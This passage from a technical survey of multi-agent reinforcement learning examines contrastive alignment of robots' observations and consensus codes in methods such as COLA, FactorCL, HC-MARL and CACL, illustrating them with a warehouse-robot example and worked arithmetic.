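The theorem assumes fixed sets $S_k$, but what a robot observes changes as it moves. When robot 1 turns a corner, the door drops out of $S_1$, and it may return some steps later. Daunhawer and colleagues' version of the theorem requires shared variables to have the same value in both views. They list occlusion among the accidents that can violate this requirement, but for a team of robots occlusion is routine. An encoder that reads a robot's history, as Xu and colleagues tried in COLA, can also represent variables the robot no longer sees. However, it represents the door as it was when the robot last saw it, which may differ from what a teammate sees now.

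Views are often not reversible either. The theorem allows a view to omit a variable entirely, but not to show it ambiguously. If a laser return could come from either a closed door or a parked pallet, no encoder can recover the door's state from that one scan. The all-zero observation of a dead agent in StarCraft II is an extreme case, since it is compatible with every state of the battle.

The theorem assumes continuous variables, but many variables in these environments are discrete, which changes which encoding is best. Suppose the door is either open or closed, with the batteries as before. An encoding of the door alone takes two values, so its entropy is minus infinity and the loss is infinite. If each robot instead outputs the average of the door state (0 or 1) and its own battery charge, the outputs fill the range from 0 to 1 uniformly, the average distance between the two robots'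 outputs is only 1/6, and the loss is 0.17. Private information enters the encoding because it spreads the encodings out. With a finite number of negatives, the penalty for bunching is finite, so the incentive to encode private information is weaker but still present.

Daunhawer and colleagues found that some private information survives in the encodings. They trained encoders on computer-generated images of objects paired with short descriptions, whose wording followed one of five patterns unrelated to the image. A classifier recovered the pattern from the text encodings in 48–80% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from guessing if the patterns were equally common. Continuous private variables, such as the object's rotation, largely disappeared.

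They also varied the length of the encoding, which the theorem assumes to match the number of shared variables. With fewer than three or four numbers, the encoding lost shared variables such as the object's shape and position. When it was longer than necessary, it also represented the object's colour, which image and text shared only approximately. In the warehouse, the right length is two for robots 1 and 2, one for robots 1 and 3, and zero for a robot at the far end of the building. These lengths change as the robots drive, but the designer has to choose a single length for all pairs and times.

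Finally, the robots' policy determines the distribution of states. The theorem requires practically every combination of hidden variables to occur, but trained robots may stop visiting closed doors. New data then gives the encoder no signal about whether the door is open, so it may discard that information even though every robot can see the door. The proof also applies to the exact minimum of the loss on unlimited data from a fixed distribution. When a contrastive loss is trained alongside reinforcement learning, its minimum shifts, because each improvement in the policy changes which variables vary and which are correlated.

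### Views that are correlated but do not overlap

Suppose robot 4 stays at the loading dock and sees only whether the waiting lorry comes from the northern or southern supplier. Robot 1 sees whether the target shelf is in the northern or southern half of the warehouse. Neither sees the other's variable, so the shared block is empty. But northern lorries usually bring orders for northern shelves, and the two variables agree 90% of the time.

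If both halves are equally common, the co-occurrence ratio that InfoNCE learns is 0.45/0.25 = 1.8 for a matching lorry and shelf and 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 for a mismatch. The two views have 0.53 bits of mutual information, so training can lower the loss by placing northern lorries near northern shelves in the latent space. This may explain why Lo and colleagues found that the objective still worked when agents' observations did not overlap.

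Whether such a correlation enters the encoding depends partly on the encoding's capacity. In one simulation by Daunhawer and colleagues, some variables kept the same value across the two views only a quarter of the time and had noise added otherwise. When these variables were independent of the reliably shared ones and the encoding had no spare capacity, R² for them was 0.00. It rose to 0.87 when they depended causally on the reliably shared ones. In the experiment with images and text, spare capacity was enough for the encoding to include the loosely matched colour. Daunhawer and colleagues conclude that an encoder without capacity limits can represent any shared factor, whether or not it is truly the same in both views.

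Robot 4 could use its encoding to guess where the team will be needed and be right nine times out of ten. But the encoding does not separate what the robot saw from what usually occurs with it. If the suppliers swap schedules, or if the correlation existed only because an earlier policy sent robots north whenever a northern lorry arrived, robot 4's encoding will resemble robot 1's when it should not.

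### Shortcut features

Some variables are shared and reliable but useless for deciding what to do. For example, if every robot's observation includes a step counter, the counter is enough to identify the partner, without any information about the shelf or the door.

If shifts last 100 steps and the 63 negatives among 64 candidates are drawn at random from many shifts, guessing gives a loss of ln 64, about 4.16. An encoder that represents only the counter can reach a loss of about 0.39, because it makes an error only when a negative comes from the same step of some shift. If the observation also contains a map number and the data come from ten equally common maps, representing both the counter and the map number lowers the loss to about 0.04, which leaves almost no gradient to teach the encoder about the door.

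The theorem does not predict this failure, because the counter, the map number and the door are all shared, and a long enough encoding contains all of them at the exact minimum. Shortcuts matter because training stops short of that minimum and encodings have limited length. The ceiling on InfoNCE also matters, because with 64 candidates it can certify at most 6 bits, and the counter alone has 6.6 bits.

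An image experiment by Yao and colleagues may show the same effect. They rendered scenes in groups of three views that differed only in the positions of the object and the spotlight, so the views shared the object's class, all colours and all rotations. The encoder recovered the class perfectly and the background colour with an R² of 0.92, but R² was only 0.32 for the object's colour, under 0.3 for its rotation and 0.00 for the spotlight's colour. Yao and colleagues attribute the losses to their finite collection of images, in which exact matches between views were rarely available. Class and background may also have identified the partner view so well that the subtler variables hardly affected the loss, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

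Liang and colleagues split the mutual information between two views into a part that bears on the task, $I(X_1; X_2; Y)$, and a remainder that does not, $I(X_1; X_2 \mid Y)$. Here $Y$ is whatever the task requires, in this case the right action, and the remainder is what the views still have in common once that action is known. Robots 1 and 2 share 3 bits about the shelf, 1 bit about the door and a step counter that does not affect the right action, so the remainder is 6.6 of their 10.6 shared bits. Ordinary contrastive training raises the sum of the two parts, regardless of which part the increase comes from.

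The simplest fix is to leave the counter and the map number out of the encoder's input. Where that is impossible, as with a floor plan visible in every camera image, drawing negatives from the same shift removes the incentive to encode the map, as in Ziarko and colleagues' work on Sokoban. Drawing negatives from the same step of other shifts does the same for the counter. A time window only blurs the counter, because step 10 and step 80 remain easy to tell apart. Which shared variables matter depends on the task. If the shift ends at step 100, for example, a robot needs the counter to avoid starting a long trip at step 98.

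### Whether the shared part is enough to act on

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, define what a representation must keep for a single agent that sees the full state. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. A representation $\phi$ is sufficient if

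$$\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; Q^*(s_1,a) = Q^*(s_2,a) \quad \text{for every action } a .$$

It may merge two states only if every action is worth the same in both.

"Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?" compares three objectives. Forward information, $I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t)$, measures how well the current representation and action predict the next representation. Maximising it gives a representation that is sufficient for optimal control under any reward that depends on the state. The other two objectives are not sufficient. State-only information, $I(Z_{t+k}; Z_t)$, leaves out the action, and inverse information, $I(A_t; Z_{t+k} \mid Z_t)$, measures how well the current representation and a later one reveal the current action.

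The counterexample for the state-only objective has four states and two actions. Two of the states lead to the same pair of successors, but with the actions swapped. Under a random policy, both have the same distribution of next states, so a representation that merges them still maximises the objective. The best policy has to act differently in these two states, and planning with the merged representation earned a return of 0.5 where 1.0 was possible.

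The problem also appeared in a video game in which a gripper must be open to catch falling fruit. Rakelly and colleagues trained encoders on 50,000 transitions from random play, froze them, and then trained agents on the representations. The gripper's state depends only on the latest action, so the current state carries no information about the gripper's future state. The state-only encoder discarded the gripper's state, which could be predicted from the representation no better than chance. In a version without the gripper, the inverse encoder represented the fruit poorly because the agent does not control it. The forward objective gave useful representations in every test.

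Aligning simultaneous observations involves neither the action nor the future, so the encoding can omit information a robot needs to choose well. For example, continuing to the shelf might be worth 10 with a full battery and 0 with an empty one, while recharging is worth 6 either way. The aligned encoding is the same in both cases. If both are equally likely, a robot that acts on the encoding alone does best to recharge every time, for an average of 6, while a robot that knows its charge averages 8. The argument applies only when the encoding replaces the observation, because a robot that also reads its own sensors still knows its charge.

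Adding a prediction of the future helps only if the prediction includes the action. A term that pairs a robot's message with the robot's own later encoding but omits the action is a state-only objective, and the gripper example shows what such a term may lose. Rakelly and colleagues acknowledge that forward information also has a defect, since it retains everything predictable, including irrelevant details such as a step counter. They also assume a fully visible state and leave partial observability to later work, so their positive result for forward information does not carry over to a robot that sees three variables out of many.

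### Keeping what only one agent sees

The private part of a view can be most of what a task needs. Let the right joint plan $Y$ for robots 1 and 3 depend on the shelf (3 bits), the door (1 bit) and which of four aisles is blocked (2 bits). Liang and colleagues divide the information that both views together carry about $Y$ into

$$I(X_1, X_3; Y) = \underbrace{I(X_1; X_3; Y)}_{\text{door: 1 bit}} + \underbrace{I(X_1; Y \mid X_3)}_{\text{shelf: 3 bits}} + \underbrace{I(X_3; Y \mid X_1)}_{\text{aisle: 2 bits}} .$$

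They prove that ideal contrastive representations, those that contain only shared information about the task, lose exactly the last two terms, which they call the uniqueness gap. The gap here is 5 of 6 bits, so someone who knows only the door has to guess among the remaining 32 plans. Contrastive learning suits tasks in which the views are redundant, meaning that either one would nearly suffice. When teammates see different things because they are in different places, their views are often not redundant.

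Their method, FactorCL, trains separate representations for shared and private information. For the private part of view 1 it uses the identity

$$I(X_1; Y \mid X_3) = I(X_1; Y) - I(X_1; X_3) + I(X_1; X_3 \mid Y) .$$

Suppose robots 1 and 3 also see the step counter. The three terms on the right are then 4 bits (shelf and door), 7.6 bits (door and counter) and 6.6 bits (counter). The counter cancels, leaving 4 − 7.6 + 6.6 = 3 bits, which is the information about the shelf. Since training maximises the whole expression, FactorCL uses lower bounds such as InfoNCE for the added terms and an upper bound for the subtracted term.

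The task $Y$ is usually unknown when representations are trained, so FactorCL uses an altered copy of each view in its place, assuming that the alteration preserves what the task needs and changes the rest. The table compares FactorCL's accuracy on three datasets with that of ordinary contrastive learning across views.

| Task | Ordinary contrastive | FactorCL without labels | FactorCL with labels |
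|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting mortality and disease from hospital records | 66.7% | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| Detecting humour in talks | 50.1% | 60.5% | 63.5% |
| Detecting sarcasm in television shows | 53.5% | 55.8% | 69.9% |

Without labels, the gain was large only for humour, so the altered copies are evidently a poor substitute for knowing the task. The separation was also incomplete. On the synthetic data, the representation meant to capture the first view's private source contained 7.8 bits of information about that source but 9.5 bits about the shared one.

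Dufumier, Castillo Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *What to align in multimodal contrastive learning?*, criticise the method's reliance on altered copies. For example, altering a picture of a flower safely requires knowing whether its caption mentions the colour. They also object that errors accumulate across the separate estimates and that the method ignores synergy, the information that exists only in the combination of views. Suppose the target shelf and the blocked aisle can each be on the left or the right, with all four combinations equally likely, and the route is clear if the two sides differ. Robot 1 knows only the shelf's side and robot 3 only the aisle's, so neither alone has any information about whether the route is clear, but together they can determine it. The shared and private parts of the task information are zero, and the synergy is 1 bit.

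In Liang and colleagues' decomposition, this bit counts as private information twice, once for robot 1 and once for robot 3, and the shared term becomes −1 to compensate. That difference in definition may explain a disagreement about sarcasm. Liang and colleagues attribute sarcasm to cues private to one channel, such as tone of voice, whereas *To Align or Not to Align* (2025) estimates almost no private information in the same dataset's video (0.02) and audio (0.01), against 0.20 for synergy. It also found that explicit alignment can lower performance when most of the relevant information is in one view.

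CoMM, the alternative by Dufumier and colleagues, feeds all views into one network that produces a single fused representation. It applies the contrastive loss to differently altered versions of the whole input, so any task-relevant information, from one view or a combination, can help match them. Additional terms match the fused representation with one computed from a single view while the others are masked. In a controlled test with pairs of images, CoMM was the only method tested that captured shared, private and synergistic information. However, CoMM assumes that the alterations preserve everything the task needs, and *InfMasking* (2025) argues that it still favours shared and private information over synergy.

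All of these experiments use images, text, audio or sensor records, and the system has both views when it makes its prediction. Robots that act separately don't have each other's views. Robot 1 could run a network like CoMM with its teammates' inputs masked and, in the ideal case, recover everything relevant in its own view, including the battery and the shelf. To know whether the route is clear, it would still need to learn from robot 3 which side the blocked aisle is on.

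## Inferring one discrete code without communication

Agents with no communication channel, or too little bandwidth to rely on one, can still use shared information if each can compute it from its own observation and reach the same result as its teammates. COLA, by Xu and colleagues, trains agents to do this with a discrete label. Each agent assigns its own observation to one of $K$ classes and takes the class number as its consensus code, so the agents exchange no messages when they act.

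In the warehouse, code 3 might come to stand for a closed door. Robots 1 and 3 both see the door, so both could infer code 3, and their policies could learn coordinated responses, such as robot 3 opening the door while robot 1 waits with its load. Each robot computes the code from its own observation, so the code gives it no new information, but having the same code might make coordinated responses easier to learn.

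### The student and the teacher

COLA adapts DINO, a method that Caron and colleagues published in 2021 for training image encoders without labels. It uses two networks of the same structure, a student and a teacher. Both are small, because observations in these environments are short lists of numbers, not images. Each network reads an observation $z$ and outputs $K$ numbers, written $g_S(z)$ for the student and $g_T(z)$ for the teacher. A softmax turns these into probabilities over the classes:

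$$P_S(z)^{(i)} = \frac{e^{\,g_S(z)^{(i)}/\tau_S}}{\sum_k e^{\,g_S(z)^{(k)}/\tau_S}}, \qquad P_T(z)^{(i)} = \frac{e^{\,(g_T(z)^{(i)}-\lambda^{(i)})/\tau_T}}{\sum_k e^{\,(g_T(z)^{(k)}-\lambda^{(k)})/\tau_T}} .$$

The temperatures $\tau_S$ and $\tau_T$ work as in InfoNCE. Centring means subtracting the centre $\lambda$, a running average of the teacher's outputs over many observations.

Gradient descent trains only the student. The teacher's weights are an exponential moving average of the student's, updated as $\theta_T \leftarrow m\,\theta_T + (1-m)\,\theta_S$. With $m = 0.99$, for example, each update closes 1% of the gap between the two networks' weights, so halving the gap would take 69 updates if the student's weights stayed fixed. The student therefore learns from a target that changes slowly, even while its own weights change quickly.

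The loss compares the teacher's output for one agent with the student's output for another, over all ordered pairs:

$$L = \sum_{a \neq b} H\big(P_T(z^a), P_S(z^b)\big), \qquad H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i .$$

$H$ is the cross-entropy, which is small when $q$ gives high probability to the classes that $p$ favours. Three robots give six terms per time step, and a StarCraft squad of 27 marines gives 702. Training needs the observations of all agents, but acting does not, because an agent's code is the student's most probable class, $c^a = \arg\max_i P_S(z^a)^{(i)}$, which depends only on $z^a$.

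The agent then converts its code to a one-hot vector of length $K$, with the one in position $c^a$. A small layer compresses this vector when $K$ is large, and the policy network takes the result as input along with the observation. The reward signal does not train the student.

### Two robots and four classes

This example uses robots 1 and 2 at one moment, with $K = 4$, $\tau_T = 0.5$ and $\tau_S = 1$. The outputs in the table are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

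| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Teacher's output for robot 1 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Teacher's probability for robot 1 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Teacher's output for robot 2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Teacher's probability for robot 2 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Student's output for robot 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
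| Student's probability for robot 1 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Student's output for robot 2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Student's probability for robot 2 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Robot 1 infers code 2 and robot 2 infers code 1. The cross-entropy is 0.85 between the teacher's probabilities for robot 2 and the student's for robot 1, and 1.30 with the robots swapped, for a total loss of 2.15. The gradient on each student output is the student's probability minus the teacher's. For robot 2, that is 0.41 − 0.15 = 0.26 for class 1 and 0.34 − 0.60 = −0.26 for class 2. A step that subtracted these gradients from the outputs would lower class 1 from 1.2 to 0.94 and raise class 2 from 1.0 to 1.26, so robot 2 would also infer code 2.

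Centring determines which class the robots converge on. The teacher's largest raw output is class 1 for both robots, and without centring it would give class 1 a probability of 0.82 for robot 1 and 0.75 for robot 2. But class 1 also has a high output for most other observations, as its centre of 2.6 shows. Centring removes this general preference and leaves what is unusual about the current observations, which favours class 2. Without centring, the robots could agree perfectly by putting every observation in class 1.

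If the teacher's outputs became the same for every observation, the centre would soon equal them, so all centred outputs would be zero and each of the four classes would get a probability of one quarter. The loss for a pair could then not fall below ln 4, about 1.39, whereas confident agreement brings it close to zero. Centring thus pulls the teacher towards equal probabilities, and a low teacher temperature counteracts this by magnifying small differences. At $\tau_T = 0.04$, a class whose centred output is just 0.1 above the other three gets 80% of the probability.

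Together, centring and a low temperature favour codes that are confident for each observation and varied across observations, but they do not ensure that the codes describe anything useful. A step counter is a shortcut here too, because the loss would be close to its minimum if the four codes stood for the four quarters of the shift.

### Why the code is discrete

Xu and colleagues rejected a continuous vector because the vectors that different agents infer always differ slightly. Suppose the robots instead inferred a single number, and each turned left if it was above 0.5. Inferences of 0.49 and 0.51 would send them in different directions. With a discrete code, a small difference between two robots' outputs usually disappears when each takes its most probable class. Xu and colleagues also expected a discrete code to make it easier and more robust to train the consensus builder together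 with the policy.

Rounding also makes some differences larger. In the worked case, the student's probabilities for robot 2's two leading classes were 0.41 and 0.34, so a slight change in the robot's observation could have switched the code. Near a boundary between classes, two robots with almost the same probabilities can receive completely different inputs to their policies, whereas a continuous vector would keep those inputs close. A discrete code is therefore the better choice if observations rarely fall near a boundary, which depends on how well training has separated the classes.

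*Learning to Collaborate by Grouping* (Ruan, Hao and colleagues, 2023) gives further reasons to use discrete codes: they form tighter, better-separated clusters, vary less during training, and limit the effect of noise because an input can only map to one of a few vectors. The paper's method, CoS, obtains its code differently. An encoder reads an agent's recent observations, actions and rewards, and the code is the nearest entry in a learned list of vectors, the codebook. A decoder must reconstruct the history from that entry. A contrastive term pulls successive versions of the same codebook entry together, so that its meaning does not drift, and pushes different entries apart.

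CoS has no term that compares the codes of two agents in the same state. Agents with the same code form a group with a common subtask, and a team can have several groups at once. One policy outputs an action from the code alone, a second outputs one from the code and the observation, and the agent executes the sum. On a grid navigation task, four agents finished in 19.8 ± 1.1 steps on average, against 21.2 ± 0.7 for MAPPO, a standard method whose agents act separately after joint training. With six agents, the averages were 23.1 and 23.2. With ten, every method averaged exactly 25 steps, presumably the time limit, so that setting doesn't show which method is faster.

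### What COLA improved

Xu and colleagues added the code to existing algorithms and compared each with its original version. They first used the multi-agent particle environments, simple two-dimensional worlds in which dots try to reach or catch things. The base algorithm here was MADDPG, which gives each agent its own policy and, during training only, a value estimator whose inputs include the state and all agents' actions. They set $K = 4$ and ran every experiment with five random seeds.

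COLA improved on MADDPG in all three tasks. In one, three predators hunted a prey that followed fixed rules. In another, agents had to spread out over landmarks. Xu and colleagues designed the third, Cooperative Pantomime, in which two agents must each reach a target landmark. Each agent knows only the other's target and they cannot exchange messages, so each has to infer its own target from its partner's movements.

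Pantomime is an unusual test of alignment because, at the start of an episode, the target each agent needs is visible only to its partner. The two agents' observations share no information about that target, so a code on which they agree should ignore it. Once one agent has learned to move in a way that depends on its partner's target, though, the partner's observations also contain information about the target. A common code could then represent it, and the loss would train the partner to infer the target from the movement. It is unclear whether this happened, since Xu and colleagues report only the learning curves for this task and did not examine what the codes represented.

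They then combined COLA with QMIX and tested it on six maps from the StarCraft II benchmark and three short scenarios from Google Research Football. They compared this with plain QMIX and more elaborate methods derived from it. In StarCraft, COLA-QMIX had the best learning curves on two maps with only one unit type, five marines against six and 27 against 30. It also did well on MMM2, where the squad mixes marines, marauders and a medical transport. On the easy maps, the gain over QMIX was slight.

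In football, COLA-QMIX beat the other methods in almost all scenarios. The benefit was clearest for corner kicks, where the other players have to fit their runs to the kick. The results for both environments are shown only as curves, with no table of final win rates for calculating the size of a gain.

Larger networks often learn better, so Xu and colleagues compared network sizes. COLA-QMIX's reinforcement learning networks were 105% of the size of QMIX's, while those of the rival methods ranged from 161% to 373%. A larger policy network is therefore unlikely to explain the gain. The comparison covers only the reinforcement learning networks, so it apparently leaves out the student and the teacher, which add computation during training.

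In the appendix, Xu and colleagues also tested whether the code could stand in for the global state. On StarCraft maps, they compared versions with and without the code of VDN, which adds up the agents' individual values and does not use the state to combine them. They concluded that the code can serve as a shared signal, as the state does in QMIX.

### Choosing the number of classes

The number of classes $K$ limits a code to at most $\log_2 K$ bits, which is 2 bits for four classes and 5 bits for 32. Robots 1 and 2 share 16 combinations of shelf and door, so four classes would force them to merge situations that require different routes, while 16 classes could give each combination its own code. If robot 3 joins and the three robots have only the door in common, two classes are enough.

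Xu and colleagues used $K = 4$ classes on easy maps and $K = 32$ on harder ones. They tested this choice by comparing 4, 8, 16 and 32 classes on two StarCraft maps. On the easy map 3s5z, agents learned faster with small values of $K$, and 32 classes gave the worst result. On the very hard map MMM2, 16 or 32 classes were clearly better than 4 or 8. They recommend larger values for more complex tasks and leave how to choose $K$ to later research.

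The result on 3s5z is probably poor because extra classes split situations that call for the same behaviour. Each code then appears in fewer training examples, the policy has to learn the same response several times, and teammates have more ways to end up with different codes. Task difficulty is also only a rough guide to the number of classes, because a task can be hard for reasons unrelated to how many situations the agents must tell apart. For example, a battle that demands precise timing might need only two codes, "wait" and "attack".

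### Whether the agents really agree

Xu and colleagues never report how often two agents infer the same code, although the method's name stands for consensus learning. Their closest evidence is a case study of MMM2, in which they plotted the states of the battle in two dimensions and coloured each by the inferred code. States with the same code tended to lie close together and to have similar returns. The codes also matched recognisable stages of the battle, such as splitting up, pulling back the medical transport and the marauders, and attacking.

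This is evidence that the codes reflect the global state, but it doesn't establish that units agree on a code. Each unit might infer a sensible code from its own view while its neighbour infers a different one at the same moment. The case study also cannot show whether the code changed a unit's behaviour, because the policy receives the observation that produced the code too.

Agreement across a whole team is much harder to achieve than agreement between two agents. Suppose each agent independently infers the most common code with a probability of 95%. Five marines would all infer it 77% of the time, but 27 marines would do so only 25% of the time. Real errors would not be independent, since nearby units see similar things, but a large squad could still disagree often when the situation changes. Agreement rates can also be high by chance. If one of two codes covers 90% of all steps, two agents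 that choose codes at random in these proportions agree 82% of the time.

### Several codes for different time spans

HC-MARL (Feng et al.) trains several consensus builders like COLA's. One takes the current observation as input, and the others take stacks of past observations, which also show how fast teammates are moving. Each builder produces its own code, and an attention mechanism, a small network that assigns weights to its inputs, combines the codes into one vector. The policy and the value estimator both receive this vector.

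Feng and colleagues expect the weights to favour the short-term code when robots are about to collide and the long-term codes when they divide up a search area. They report no weights from actual runs, so it remains unclear whether the mechanism works this way.

They built HC-MARL on MAPPO and compared it with MAPPO itself and with HAPPO, a variant for teams whose members differ. The tests used simulated wheeled robots and five random seeds. In Predator-Prey, the robots had to catch one moving target. In Rendezvous, they had to gather without a specified meeting point, and in Navigation, they had to pass two obstacles without colliding. The table shows the steps each team needed after training, with standard errors.

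| Task and number of robots | MAPPO | HAPPO | HC-MARL | Saving over the better baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey, 3 | 720 ± 60 | 740 ± 50 | 580 ± 45 | 19% |
| Predator-Prey, 5 | 550 ± 65 | 640 ± 60 | 510 ± 55 | 7% |
| Predator-Prey, 10 | 520 ± 60 | 530 ± 60 | 450 ± 55 | 13% |
| Rendezvous, 3 | 575 ± 25 | 585 ± 35 | 550 ± 25 | 4% |
| Rendezvous, 5 | 640 ± 35 | 645 ± 40 | 610 ± 40 | 5% |
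| Rendezvous, 10 | 670 ± 35 | 695 ± 45 | 620 ± 45 | 7% |
| Navigation, 3 | 635 ± 55 | 630 ± 70 | 520 ± 40 | 17% |
| Navigation, 5 | 710 ± 60 | 680 ± 70 | 590 ± 65 | 13% |
| Navigation, 10 | 960 ± 60 | 890 ± 75 | 700 ± 65 | 21% |

HC-MARL needed the fewest steps in every setting, but in Rendezvous the reductions are about as large as the standard errors. Feng and colleagues write that ten robots in Navigation needed 40% fewer steps with HC-MARL than with MAPPO and 30% fewer than with HAPPO, but the reductions calculated from their step counts are 27% and 21%.

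They did not compare HC-MARL with COLA, but two ablations on Rendezvous partly make up for this. With a single layer and no stacks of past observations, HC-MARL is essentially COLA on top of MAPPO, and it earned less reward than the version with five layers. Ten layers did worse than five, which they attribute to more complex and less stable training. The other ablation varied the number of classes $K$, including $K = 1$, where every robot always has the same code and the code therefore carries no information. HC-MARL earned more reward with every larger $K$, so the extra input and the extra network layers alone do not explain the gain. The best $K$ was 4 for three or five robots and 8 for ten.

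Feng and colleagues also ran the trained policies on e-pucks, palm-sized wheeled robots, in a room where a motion-capture system tracked positions. Robots using HC-MARL caught the prey in 16% fewer steps than those using MAPPO and gathered in 10% fewer. In Navigation, they travelled 30% less distance and hit no obstacles. These reductions are similar to those in simulation, although measuring positions centrally removes much of the difficulty of partial observation.

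### Consensus as a filter for advice

*CCKS* uses consensus to decide whose advice an agent should follow. Unlike COLA, it requires the agents to communicate. Each agent $i$ computes a consensus vector $c_i$ from its own observation with a small network, trained by contrastive learning to make all agents' vectors as similar as possible. The agent's action-value network takes this vector and the observation as input, much as in COLA. The agents train without a central value estimator, which makes coordination harder to learn.

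An agent also broadcasts its observation, its consensus vector and a summary of its own value estimates. A teammate replies as a teacher if it has met that observation before, its value estimates are at least as decisive as the asker's, and its estimate falls within the range of the asker's own. Its reply consists of the probabilities with which it would choose each action. The asker weights each teacher $t$ by

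$$\mu_t = \frac{e^{E_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{E_{t'}}}, \qquad E_t = -\lVert c_i - c_t \rVert \cdot H_t .$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy of the teacher's value estimates for the asker's observation, which is low when the teacher strongly prefers one action. The weighted probabilities give every action a score. If the asker has chosen one of the lowest-scoring actions, it samples again, which the paper calls thinking twice. The score also adds a small bonus or penalty to the reward.

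The formula is based on the idea that advice is most useful from a teammate who perceives a similar situation, but it does not always favor such teammates. It multiplies distance by uncertainty, so a very confident teacher gets a high weight however far away its consensus vector is. For example, a teacher at distance 0.2 with entropy 1 has $E_t = -0.2$, and one at distance 2 with entropy 0.05 has $E_t = -0.1$, so the more distant teacher gets 52% of the weight. Adding distance and uncertainty instead would avoid this. If the consensus vectors collapse to the same value, all distances are zero and the filter gives every teacher equal weight.

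On several StarCraft maps and football scenarios, with five seeds each, CCKS learned faster than independent Q-learning, on which it builds, and three methods for decentralised learning or action advice. The paper does not compare CCKS with COLA. On one StarCraft map, 2s3z, removing the consensus model slightly lowered the win rate and made it less consistent. Removing the scores caused a more noticeable decline at some points in training, so much of the benefit may come from the advice itself. The paper reports all results as curves, without final numbers.

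### Other ways to reach a common signal

Recent methods also aim for coordination without messages but rely less on a discrete label. *Learning to Interact in World Latent* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains a representation that captures the relations between agents and information about the task by directly modelling communication protocols. The agents then act separately. *Distilling Collaborative Dynamics into Latent Space for Implicit Coordination* (2026) similarly moves knowledge about collaboration into a latent space for robot arms that work together. Each arm acts on its own camera image, the record of its joint positions and movements, and a common instruction.

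Agents can also guess what their teammates will do, but *Decentralized Consensus Inference-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Constrained UAV Pursuit-Evasion Game* (2025) points out that agents with different views may make inconsistent guesses. Its method therefore trains drones to infer a consensus within a hierarchy of high-level and low-level policies.

If a central computer can see everything, the problem of disagreement disappears. Zhao, Gao and Li (2026), in *Bridging MARL to SARL*, feed all agents' observations into one network, which produces a single consensus vector $c$. All agents then act at once, with the joint policy

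$$\pi(a \mid o) = \pi^c(c \mid o)\prod_i \pi^i(a^i \mid o, c) .$$

Every factor contains the same $c$ and all observations $o$. In COLA, agent $i$ has only its own observation and its own inference $c^i$, which may differ from its teammates'. Zhao and colleagues report better results than earlier centralised and multi-agent methods on StarCraft, football and simulated robot bodies, but only where the controller observes everything. They list warehouse robots as a suitable application, which is true of warehouses with reliable central tracking and fast connections.

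A team might also train with messages and then learn to do without them. In *From Explicit Communication to Tacit Cooperation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) let agents share information early in training while each learns to reconstruct it from its own past observations. The policy receives a mixture of shared and reconstructed information, and the shared portion gradually falls to zero. This can only work to the extent that an agent's own history reveals what its teammates would have sent.

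COCOM, introduced in *Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Consensus Generation* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2025), changes what the agents align with. Li and colleagues object that comparing agents only with each other can lead to trivial codes. The objection has some merit, because centring guards against a constant code but not against one that merely tracks time. However, Li and colleagues do not measure whether COLA's codes were trivial in practice.

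COCOM trains an additional network that compresses the global state and all agents' actions into a continuous consensus vector. A decoder must reconstruct the state and actions from this vector, which prevents it from being trivial. Each agent learns to predict the vector's distribution from its own history, and only these predictors remain after training. Agents may also send messages when the consensus is not enough.

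Li and colleagues tested COCOM against COLA on Hallway, in which three agents start at random positions in corridors of 2, 6 and 10 cells. Each agent sees only its own position, and the team earns a reward only if all three reach the goal at the same step. COLA performed poorly, while COCOM learned to solve the task. In an example episode, COCOM's agents moved towards the goal and exchanged messages only near the end.

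Li and colleagues attribute COLA's failure to the agents not knowing each other's positions. In principle, though, the three agents could arrive together without messages if episodes last at least ten steps. Each would count steps and wait until its remaining distance equals the time left before step 10. Neither COLA nor plain QMIX learned to do this. A code for the current situation does not teach agents to plan a joint arrival, whereas a message sent near the goal lets each agent react to where the others are.

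## Aligning the messages agents send each other

An agent gains no new information about the environment by inferring a code from its own observations, but it can gain some from a teammate's message. In the warehouse, only robot 3 sees which of the four aisles is blocked. If it broadcasts this, robot 1 gains 2 bits that it could not have worked out alone, provided it can interpret the numbers it receives.

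Agents rarely learn to interpret messages from the reward alone. Early in training, messages are arbitrary, so robot 1 does best to ignore them, and while it does, the reward does not depend on what robot 3 sends. Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* that separately trained agents often end up not using the channel at all. Alignment makes messages easier to interpret because robots send similar vectors when they see similar situations, so robot 1 can relate an incoming message to what it would have sent itself.

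But alignment can also remove the information that the receiver lacks. Under the theorem of Yao and colleagues, perfectly aligned messages from robots 1 and 3 would contain only the state of the door, which both robots already see. Aligned messages remain useful because the robots' views change. While robots 1 and 2 both see the door, training gives them the same vector for "closed". When robot 1 turns a corner and loses sight of the door, it can still act on that vector in robot 2's message.

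### How CACL trains a message

Lo and colleagues designed Communication Alignment Contrastive Learning (CACL) for agents that learn independently. Each agent has its own networks and its own estimate of future reward, and agents never exchange weights or gradients.

At each step, an agent's encoder turns its observation into 32 numbers. A small network, the message head, reduces these to four numbers between 0 and 1, which the agent broadcasts and its teammates receive one step later. The agent also joins the messages it has received into one list, compresses the list to 8 or 16 numbers, and feeds the result to a recurrent network together with its encoded observation. This network's memory determines the agent's action. The message depends only on the current observation. Lo and colleagues tried computing it from the recurrent memory, but training was less stable.

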